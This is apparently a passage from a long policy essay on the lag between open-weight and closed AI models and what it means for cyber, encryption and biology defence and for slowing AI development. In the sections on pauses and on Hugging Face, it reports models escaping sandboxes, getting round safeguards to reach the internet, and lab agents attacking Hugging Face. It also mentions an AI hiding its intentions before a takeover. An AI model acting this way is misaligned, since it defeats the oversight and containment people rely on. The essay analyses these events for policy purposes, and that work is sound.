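The models rank in the same order on both tests, as you would expect if the skills were closely related. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are almost equal at translating programs and 16 points apart at writing exploits. So at least part of the ability to write exploits seems to be separate from general programming, and a developer might be able to remove it without losing much programming ability. Four models are too few to be sure, especially as stronger models tend to do better at everything.

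K3.1 Pro's other scores suggest that trimming did it no great harm. Moonshot reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, so it is still very good at ordinary computer work. But Moonshot would have to publish the unrestricted version's score on the same test to show how much the trimming reduced its performance. Ding and Anderson also report that the recent Chinese models have improved at defence while losing offensive ability. That would be encouraging if it holds up, although a model that is better at finding flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

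It may be easier for outsiders to train the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro than to do the same with biology. The published model already solves 81% of Moonshot's security problems, so there isn't much to restore, and security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of the flaws they find. The main obstacle is the model's size, which makes fine-tuning impractical for most criminals but not for a state. As with stripped refusals, one capable team could do the work and share the result with everyone. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, considers leaving offensive security material out of training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says no existing method can remove the risk completely.

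An attacker may also not need to retrain K3.1 Pro if another public model already has the skill. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August without comparable trimming, can do some of the work that Moonshot tried to prevent. Trimming K3.1 Pro therefore protects the public only from attacks that neither GLM-5.3 nor any other untrimmed model can carry out. The same weakness makes it hard to contain a capability by persuading individual developers not to publish. If Moonshot and Tencent trim their models and Z.ai doesn't, the open-weight model most capable of hacking will probably come from Z.ai.

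### Testing a deliberately misused version

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also try to find out how dangerous the model would be if misused. Since attackers will remove the refusals and may add new skills, the developer does both to its own copy and measures the result. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in 2025.

This kind of testing lets the developer judge the model as an attacker could modify it, while the developer can still decide against release. It doesn't protect the model after publication. An ordinary safety test of gpt-oss would have measured refusals that any determined attacker could remove. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 come from ordinary tests, and so do AISI's. Casper says that few developers have adopted tampering tests and that researchers don't yet agree on which ones to use.

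The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that stops after a week of fine-tuning learns what an attacker could do in a week, and has a commercial reason not to continue. A government tester would have less reason to stop early, but would need the weights, a lot of computing power and, for biology, experts who can tell whether the model's answers would work.

Attackers' tools also improve after the test is over. A model that could do little damage on its own may do more when someone connects it to a program that plans an intrusion, runs several agents at once and keeps track of what they find. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, so it could not have tested the model with ARTEX, which first appeared in July 2026. If a tool like ARTEX made gpt-oss good at hacking, OpenAI could warn people, but it could not withdraw the model. A closed lab in the same position could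 repeat the test with the new tool and tighten its safeguards.

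## Whether a lead of a few months gives defenders enough time

A developer can't take back the abilities in weights it has published, so a closed lab's lead gives defenders only a limited time to act. This defenders' window runs from when a closed model shows a dangerous capability to when an open-weight model has it. During the window, people with access to the closed model can work to protect whatever the capability threatens. A few months is long enough to fix most of the flaws that a model finds in a well-maintained web browser, but too short to replace the world's encryption or to develop and distribute a vaccine.

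### The arithmetic of the window

If a defence takes D months and open-weight models lag by L months, people are exposed for

max(0, D − L)

months. Take a lag of five months, which is within the measured range for hacking. A software company that fixes a flaw and gets the fix onto its customers' machines in two months finishes three months before an open-weight model can find the flaw. A medical countermeasure that takes two years leaves people exposed for 19 months. The table adds a case in between, a hospital that needs nine months to replace equipment it can't update. All three durations are illustrative.

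| Defence | Time it takes | Exposure, lag of 2 months | Exposure, lag of 5 months | Exposure, lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software flaw | 2 months | None | None | None |
| Replacing hospital equipment | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months | None |
| Medical countermeasure | 24 months | 22 months | 19 months | 12 months |

Only the hospital goes from exposed to safe when the lag grows from two months to twelve. The longer lag makes no difference to the software company and still leaves a year of exposure to the disease.

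The formula assumes that defenders start work on the first day. Those who had to wait for the general release of a Mythos-class model in June 2026 started two months late, so a five-month window left them only three months. That would still be enough for a two-month repair.

Customers also don't all install a fix at once. If half of the remaining machines update each month, about 3% are still unprotected after five months, or about 31,000 out of a million. That may be tolerable for home computers, but an attacker targeting power companies needs only one unprotected machine at one of them.

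### What early access achieved

Firefox is the best-documented case of defenders using a head start to fix flaws. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser. Its maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model doesn't account for the whole increase, because Mozilla's engineers had also become much better at steering models and filtering out false alarms, according to their report *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

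OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. By June it had found 34 flaws in the operating system FreeBSD and 10 exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI now limits its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS.

Anthropic's comparison implies that Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws in 2025. A single model has now found more than that, even after Mozilla's large clean-up in the spring. Some may be in newly written code, but others are probably older flaws that earlier models couldn't find. Each new generation of closed models therefore gives defenders more to fix, and any flaws they leave unfixed will still be there for an open-weight model to find some months later.

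The lead helps defenders in this case because models of similar ability should find many of the same flaws. If Mozilla repairs everything GPT-6 Cyber can find, most of the flaws that an equally good model could reveal to an attacker will be gone by the time the attacker can download one. This is why Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

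But Mozilla has a full-time security team and was able to put its other work aside. It advises other software makers that they may have to do the same, and most can't. Finding flaws has become so easy that fixing them is now the larger bottleneck, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a repair, test it and get it to users. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings may take longer than five months to work through a list that a model produced overnight. *Daybreak* (2026) describes OpenAI tools that write repairs as well as find flaws.

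### When a fix gives away the flaw

Firefox's source code is public, and a security fix can appear there before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who reads the fix can try to work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An amateur with $1,000 might not know how to set up such a test as Epoch's researchers did, but a criminal group would have little trouble finding the money or the expertise.

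Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks on the flaws behind 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. The secrecy of Windows' source code seems to have given it only slightly more protection. Anthropic advised defenders to deploy fixes faster. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, including two weeks that Z.ai added by delaying the weights. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of individual flaws by then, but it had not closed the gap, unless Epoch tested old releases.

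Once an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an attack, the closed labs' lead no longer shortens users' exposure. Attackers can start on each fix as soon as it is public, and users are exposed until they install it. If a browser maker publishes fixes every four weeks and takes two weeks to deliver them, an attacker using GLM-5.3 has undelivered fixes to work from half the time, even if the closed labs are years ahead. Delivering fixes in two days would cut that to 7% of the time.

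Early access adds to this problem. Mozilla published 423 fixes in April, about 14 times the 30 or so it had published in a typical month, and each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, since a later model could find them without any clue. But defenders who use the lead to find more flaws also need to get the fixes installed faster, and that depends on millions of users and thousands of companies that have no access to Mythos.

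The developer who blogs at jyn.dev credits the restricted programmes with getting fixes out before open-weight models arrived, but still thinks the public is now in danger. He points to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that someone with modest savings can run day and night. He says attackers can now leave a program running until it breaks into something. He offers no measurements, but his worry is consistent with Epoch's findings.

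### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In early December the labs, the American government and several large technology companies warned about encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Two separate discoveries prompted the warnings.

Anthropic published the first on 30 November. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the newest encryption standards. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption in use today, but officials adopted the new standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, to prepare for one that could. The attack is theoretical and would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

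The second discovery is secret. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use, but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes an American official as saying that the warning was not about Anthropic's published discovery but a different one. The agencies want everyone to move to the post-quantum standards quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Anthropic, backed them the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027.

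In the second discovery, closed labs found a weakness and told the government privately, and defenders began work while almost nobody else knew what it was. Mediafax's *OpenAI, Anthropic și Microsoft cer trecerea urgentă la criptografia post-cuantică* quotes posts by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, saying that the researchers had behaved responsibly and that there was time before any techniques became public.

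But some of the defences take much longer than others. The table's timeline starts on 2 December 2026 and is based on the assumption that someone with an open-weight model could rediscover the weakness five months later.

| Defence | Deadline | Time it takes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities that use one older type of key | 15 March 2027 | 3 to 4 months | None |
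| Cloudflare moves all its systems to the new standards | End of 2027 | 13 months | 8 months |
| British organisations finish their most urgent upgrades | 1 January 2031 | 49 months | 44 months |

The Chrome date comes from IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas*, and the British date comes from The Rundown AI's *Big Tech urges faster encryption upgrades after AI discoveries* (2026). Even Cloudflare depends on its suppliers and customers. By its count, 73% of browser connections already use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of the servers behind websites support it (Tom's Hardware, *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*).

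Five months is only a guess at how long the discovery will stay secret. An open-weight model with similar benchmark scores might never find the same mathematics, particularly if the lab used an unreleased model and a great deal of computing power. But a mathematical discovery is much easier to pass on than a model's general ability, and if someone leaks it, attackers can use it without AI. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of theft from the labs. It also raises the problem that spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. No lead can solve this, because a new standard doesn't protect messages they have already stolen.

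### Biology

Amodei's worry that attackers will move faster than defenders is mainly about biology. In his July statement for Anthropic, the most optimistic scenario for defence is an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, and he says even that would take several years.

The Covid vaccines are evidence for both sides. American regulators authorised the first one about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but making and delivering enough doses for the world took much longer. At that pace, a five-month lead would still have left everyone exposed for about six months, and most people for much longer.

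Even that calculation overstates the time defenders have, because it assumes that vaccine makers can start when a closed model first shows the dangerous ability. They usually can't, since they don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. If they have to wait for the attack, the lead doesn't shorten the time people are unprotected. Work can start early on defences that protect against many pathogens, such as screening DNA orders and disinfecting indoor air. Screening mostly requires getting a few dozen suppliers to check their orders, so a determined government might manage it within months, but refitting the world's buildings to disinfect their air would take years.

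The best evidence against Amodei's fear is that bioterrorists have had little success so far. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. The usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person, so killing more people requires making and delivering more of the agent.

This is reassuring about past attackers, who had no expert to guide them, but Amodei fears a model that would provide that guidance. The median is also a poor measure of the danger when a rare attack could cause most of the deaths. If 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth killed a million people, the median would be zero and the average 10,000. Alexander thinks genocidal bioterrorism is possible, but that weaker attacks will come first.

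Neither man has direct evidence about what happens when a novice uses a strong model to try to make a pathogen, or about how much the same model speeds up a vaccine. Amodei says that such questions should be settled by testing models before release. Until then, his argument about timing seems stronger, because it holds even if only one attacker succeeds and because nobody has yet distributed a new vaccine worldwide in less than a year.

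### Whether open models help defenders more

July's open letter on open weights, published by Microsoft, suggests that restricted release would leave most defenders without the tools they need. It argues that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that many independent teams will find and repair more weaknesses than a few chosen ones. It also argues that if the world relies on a handful of closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one fails.

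There is good evidence for the first argument. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a defender, and their safeguards block the rest. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for ordinary customers, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. A version for defenders in one tier of the Daybreak programme responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the least restricted version, responded to 95%. A small hospital that hasn't gone through OpenAI's vetting can get help from GLM-5.3 straight away.

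Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself supports both arguments, because the attack came from a closed lab that had lost control of its own agents. Closed labs may also be vulnerable to theft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that the leading labs' security is at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters couldn't verify the report. If a government stole GPT-6 Cyber, it would have the model's abilities immediately, while defenders without access would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

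Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. They are probably thinking of different targets. Mozilla can automatically send one fix to hundreds of millions of people, so Delangue is right about browsers. A hospital may have to test an update on every machine it owns, and the gang will have changed its tactics before the hospital finishes.

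Amodei, who agrees with much of the letter, thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. If a developer published the weights of the strongest model on the day it was finished, the lag in the formula would be zero, and people would be exposed for as long as each defence took. The software company in the first table would go from no exposure to two months, and the hospital from four months to nine. To compensate, open release would have to cut the hospital's defence time from nine months to four.

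The Hugging Face case also supports the letter less than it seems to. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, yet it was useful against agents from OpenAI, so defenders don't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. Hugging Face is also the kind of organisation that OpenAI or Anthropic could easily have vetted in advance. Its experience shows that defenders need quick access to a model that won't refuse them. Giving a security model to thousands more hospitals and software projects would meet much of that need without giving it to ransomware gangs. However, vetting on that scale would be slow, and some applicants would lie.

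### Small disasters as a warning

Alexander is calm about open-weight models partly because he predicts that small disasters will provoke governments into acting before a large one. He cites the attacks of September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident as signs that the public would much rather react to a threat than prepare for one. In biology, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a slightly deadlier anthrax attack would come first. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because he expects such an AI to hide its intentions until it is ready.

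The events of 2026 support Alexander only in part. After months of incidents in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, Anthropic postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to tighten security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. The White House also set up voluntary reviews of certain closed models, which reportedly don't cover open ones. So the small disasters did provoke action, but most of it affected the closed labs. The ARTEX campaign led to an FBI alert but not to an American ban on open weights. Alexander could reply that nobody died and that a real disaster would be different.

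Governments have also acted without waiting for a disaster. China proposed its export ban on malicious-code technology the day before the ARTEX campaign began, and the American agencies issued their encryption warning before anyone had publicly exploited the weakness. This is more encouraging than Alexander's theory predicts, though a draft rule and a warning are much smaller steps than a ban.

His argument about biology depends on somebody attempting an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage, and he concedes that nobody might. If attempts occur at random at a rate of r a year and that interval lasts T years, the chance of no warning is

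e^(−rT).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the chance of no warning would fall to 22%. Both attack rates are invented, but even a 22% chance is uncomfortable when the next attack could kill millions.

Somebody also has to recognise the warning. If AI helped an attacker kill two people with an anthrax letter instead of one, the attack wouldn't look like the work of AI. Investigators might learn that the attacker had consulted ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps records, but they might never know if he had used a private copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi and wiped the disk. Alexander thinks hacking alone would get people's attention. That is more plausible, because security firms are good at detecting when a machine is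 issuing the commands. But it isn't obvious that a wave of AI hacking would make governments act against models that help with biology.

### Six months for closed systems to prepare

The other prediction is about open-weight models that escape human control. If the closed labs have learned to align their AI, or make it reliably do what they intend, Alexander expects that AI to have about six months to warn people, prepare for dangerous open-weight models and plan a strategy. He thinks defenders would also have the advantage after that.

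Six months would be enough to warn the public. In the encryption case, the agencies gave their warning while the details were still secret. Preparation takes longer, 13 months for Cloudflare and four years for Britain. The prediction also assumes that the closed systems are aligned, and Alexander himself says nobody yet knows how to align them. If they aren't aligned, the systems with the head start may be dangerous too.

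A more radical version of his view underlies *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors that leaves out open-weight models almost entirely. When a critic asked why, the authors said they had thought about open models a little but had very limited space. They didn't expect open-weight models to be able to build a supervirus on their own before 2028, and they thought few groups wanted one. One author said he would become much more concerned if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that would love to make such a virus and lacked only the know-how. They argued that from 2028 on, AI would be improving so quickly that a model one year behind would be irrelevant. They added that the leading AI's owners might even strike first at any rival that posed a real threat, though the authors expected few or no such rivals.

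The critic replied that in February 2028 the scenario's leading model can plan the release of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. With a lag of one year, anyone could get the same plans from an open-weight model by February 2029. The critic also asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning a year later, when people could run equally capable copies with no safeguards. The reply was that by then a far stronger AI would be guarding against such AIs.

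How good that answer is depends on how much of the work on a defence can be sped up by AI. Suppose a two-year countermeasure consists of 12 months of research and 12 months of trials, manufacturing and delivery. If AI made only the research ten times as fast, the countermeasure would still take 13.2 months, and a lag of five months would leave people exposed for about eight. If AI made everything ten times as fast, the countermeasure would take 2.4 months, well within the lag. In the imagined economy full of superintelligent AI, factories might well run faster, but trials would still need time to show whether a vaccine is safe in people.

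Faster progress could also shorten the lead. If open-weight developers sped up as much as the closed labs, defenders would have fewer months to finish their work.

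## How the lead limits what labs and governments can do

A lab that thinks AI is moving too fast for defenders, or for its own safety researchers, can slow down. But if its competitors don't, its lead shrinks, and a lab that is only a few months ahead can't keep to the slower pace for long.

### What it costs to slow down alone

Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If it runs at half speed and the followers carry on as before, it loses half a month of lead every month, so the lead is gone in eight months. If it stops, the lead is gone in four. In general, if the leader is L months ahead and runs at a fraction s of its usual speed, the followers draw level after

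L / (1 − s)

months.

| Leader's speed | Months until a four-month lead is gone | Delay to the leader's own progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 4 months |
| 50% | 8 | 4 months |
| Stopped | 4 | 4 months |

The delay is the same in every row because each month the leader delays its own work shortens its lead by a month. A leader acting alone can therefore delay its progress by the length of its lead, but any further delay puts it behind. Slowing down gradually spreads the same delay over a longer time.

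The lead also gives defenders a head start, and a lab can't use the same month both for that and for a pause to make its own models safer. If the followers don't depend on the leader, they will reach a dangerous capability on the same date whether or not the leader pauses. The leader will reach it later, so defenders will get less warning. For example, if open-weight models are five months behind in hacking and the leader pauses for six weeks, defenders will have about three and a half months to prepare for the next capability instead of five.

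### Whether the followers would slow too

If the leading labs slow down, followers that depend on their advances might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The Chinese labs distil American models, buy older training data at a fraction of its original price and adopt methods that American labs have already tested. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind American labs now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

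These figures draw on work by the think tank IFP, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, which distillation cuts by about half.

To see what this could mean for a slowdown, suppose that followers owe half their speed to the leader. When the leader drops to half speed, they drop to three-quarters. A four-month lead then lasts 16 months instead of eight, and the leader can delay its progress by eight months instead of four. If a share a of the followers' speed comes from the leader, the total delay it can afford is

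L / (1 − a).

With a seven-month lead and a share of one half, that is 14 months.

This is probably too hopeful. If the leader stops, followers can keep learning from its existing models until they catch up. So their dependence on the leader is a better reason to think they wouldn't overtake it than to think they would stay behind. Not being overtaken may be enough for someone whose main fear is Chinese military superiority, but not for someone who relies on closed labs' safeguards.

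Defences against distillation make this less predictable. If they work, the lead grows, but the followers also become less dependent on the leader and so have less reason to slow down when it does. A 13-month lead over fully independent followers would allow a 13-month delay, almost the same as in the example above.

Some forms of caution would shorten the lead less than a general slowdown. If 16 times as much compute adds 13 months to a lab's lead, each doubling adds a little over three, so American labs that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if they held finished models back for six more months of testing. Chinese labs would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the American labs' capabilities would keep growing during the delay, so it would do more to reduce misuse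 by the public than to reduce the risk of losing control of a model inside a lab.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander similarly estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set America back perhaps 1 or 2% in a race where it has ten times as much compute as China. Most of those who want a complete pause want China to pause too.

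These arguments compare countries, but a lab can also lose its lead to a rival in its own country. Amazon could catch up with a slower Anthropic if it chose to spend the money, though American law could at least make Amazon slow down too.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares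 this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Mowshowitz names signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines, but none from a Chinese lab.

OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one had got round its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Even a lab with no lead has good reason to stop in such cases, since a model that breaks out can damage the lab itself.

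Amodei wanted much more time. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposes three steps:

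1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A lab can take only the first of Amodei's steps alone. A lead of four to seven months doesn't allow a delay of one or two years unless the followers slow down too, and even the hopeful calculation above gives only 14 months. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei concedes that America's lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves, and he wants chip controls and action against distillation to lengthen that lead. His third step needs governments that have so far shown little interest. Kumari reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War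 playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that, as an interim measure, Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during the delay. If no competitor slows down, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by about six weeks. That would probably still leave it ahead of Moonshot, but perhaps not ahead of OpenAI.

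Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic finished a new model every 90 days and each made its researchers 20% faster than the last, a 14-day wait would set it back a little over two days per model, or about nine days a year. A 90-day wait would set it back about two months a year. So Anthropic can adopt the shorter wait without anyone else's agreement, but that wait barely slows development. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

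OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This proposal depends most on the developers behind the leaders. If even one of them refused to join, it would reach that level some months after the others and then overtake them.

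The labs would also need a way to tell who had reached the ceiling. One measure Pachocki suggests is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next token in a set of test texts. But each lab tests on different data, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score from the first stage of training. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards. Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

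### What the labs' safety policies say about competitors

The three largest labs have written policies on which safeguards they need before they develop or release more dangerous models. All three policies allow exceptions depending on what competitors do.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. This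 clause may not last, because Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole field and warns that its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The case for such clauses comes from marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a lab that keeps its safeguards loses customers and prevents very little harm. A careful lab that falls behind also loses its influence over how others build AI. Some outside researchers also accept the need for an exception. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that labs commit to a speed limit, with an exception for any lab that would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor".

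This reasoning works for misuse, because attackers switch to whichever model is least guarded. It works much less well for loss of control. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10% chance of disastrously losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one lab makes its model safe, the other doesn't become more dangerous, so the chance falls to 10%. The pauses of 2026 were mostly about escaping agents and internal security, and in such cases a competitor's carelessness is a poor excuse for not pausing.

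The other objection is that each lab can cite the others. At most one lab can have a significant lead at a time, so if every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were level, none would. OpenAI's condition has a different weakness. If two labs each keep a safeguard only as long as the other does, both may keep it for years, but if one wrongly suspects the other of dropping it, it could drop its own and give the other a real reason to follow.

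Embedded evaluators could help by checking what each lab does. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI has also promised to let them in, but that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with evaluators inside, American labs could still use a comparable open-weight model as an excuse.

Written policies don't fully determine what labs do. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, though no incident forced it to. Mowshowitz also notes Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, but finds no explanation of how Amodei would know. The promise also seems to conflict with the policy. If Anthropic's next model were unsafe and OpenAI were a month behind, the promise would require Anthropic to stop, but the policy apparently wouldn't.

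### Rules that would still work without a lead

Governments can bind several labs at once, which removes part of the problem. But many of their rules apply only to closed labs, and those rules would do little against misuse if open-weight models caught up.

| Rule | Covers open-weight models? | Effect on misuse if they caught up |
|---|---|---|
| American voluntary reviews | Reportedly not | Very little |
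| EU AI Act | Yes, if they pose systemic risk | Some, before publication |
| Mandatory testing before release (proposed) | Yes | Depends on how many countries take part |
| Screening of DNA orders | Applies to any attacker who orders DNA | Still works |
| Faster security updates | Apply whatever model the attacker uses | Still work |

The White House's voluntary reviews assess the hacking ability of certain closed models, according to The Next Web. A developer could apparently publish the weights of an equally dangerous model without a review. In the summer, Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold Chinese models to the same safety standards as American ones, but that there were still no detailed standards for American models.

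The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but not if they pose what the law calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The compute threshold is low enough to cover China's largest training runs, unlike the threshold in Beijing's draft export controls.

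A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models before release. Because published models are hard to monitor, the code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but this can't undo the release of weights. The Commission would have trouble fining a developer that has no office or revenue in Europe.

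Mandatory testing can prevent harm from open weights only if it happens before publication. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. This schedule suits closed models because their developers can fix them after a bad result. If an open-weight model failed its second test, people would already have had copies for months.

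Testing also has to cover every developer that could publish a dangerous model. If an American rule had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the open-weight lag would have stayed the same, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei suggests China might agree to limited cooperation, because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so few developers would have to agree.

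Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses, so it prevents more risk as open-weight models improve. In the invented example of marginal risk, an attacker's chance of success with the best open-weight model rose from 5% to 28%. If the attack needs made-to-order DNA and screening stops nine attackers out of ten, screening would cut those chances to 0.5% and 2.8%, preventing 4.5 percentage points of risk at first and about 25 later. Meanwhile, the risk prevented by the closed lab's safeguards fell from 25 points to two.

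Screening DNA orders has a weakness, because attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't check. But DNA suppliers are easier to police than people who have downloaded a model, because they have to ship a physical product to a customer. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the United States had a national policy on screening by late November 2026.

Faster security updates also help against any attacker, and they make it less risky for the leading lab to slow down. With a five-month lead, a hospital that needs nine months to replace its equipment is already exposed for four months, and any pause by the lab adds to that. If the government paid for the hospital to do the work in four months, the hospital would finish a month before the lead ran out, and the lab could use that month to train its next model more carefully.
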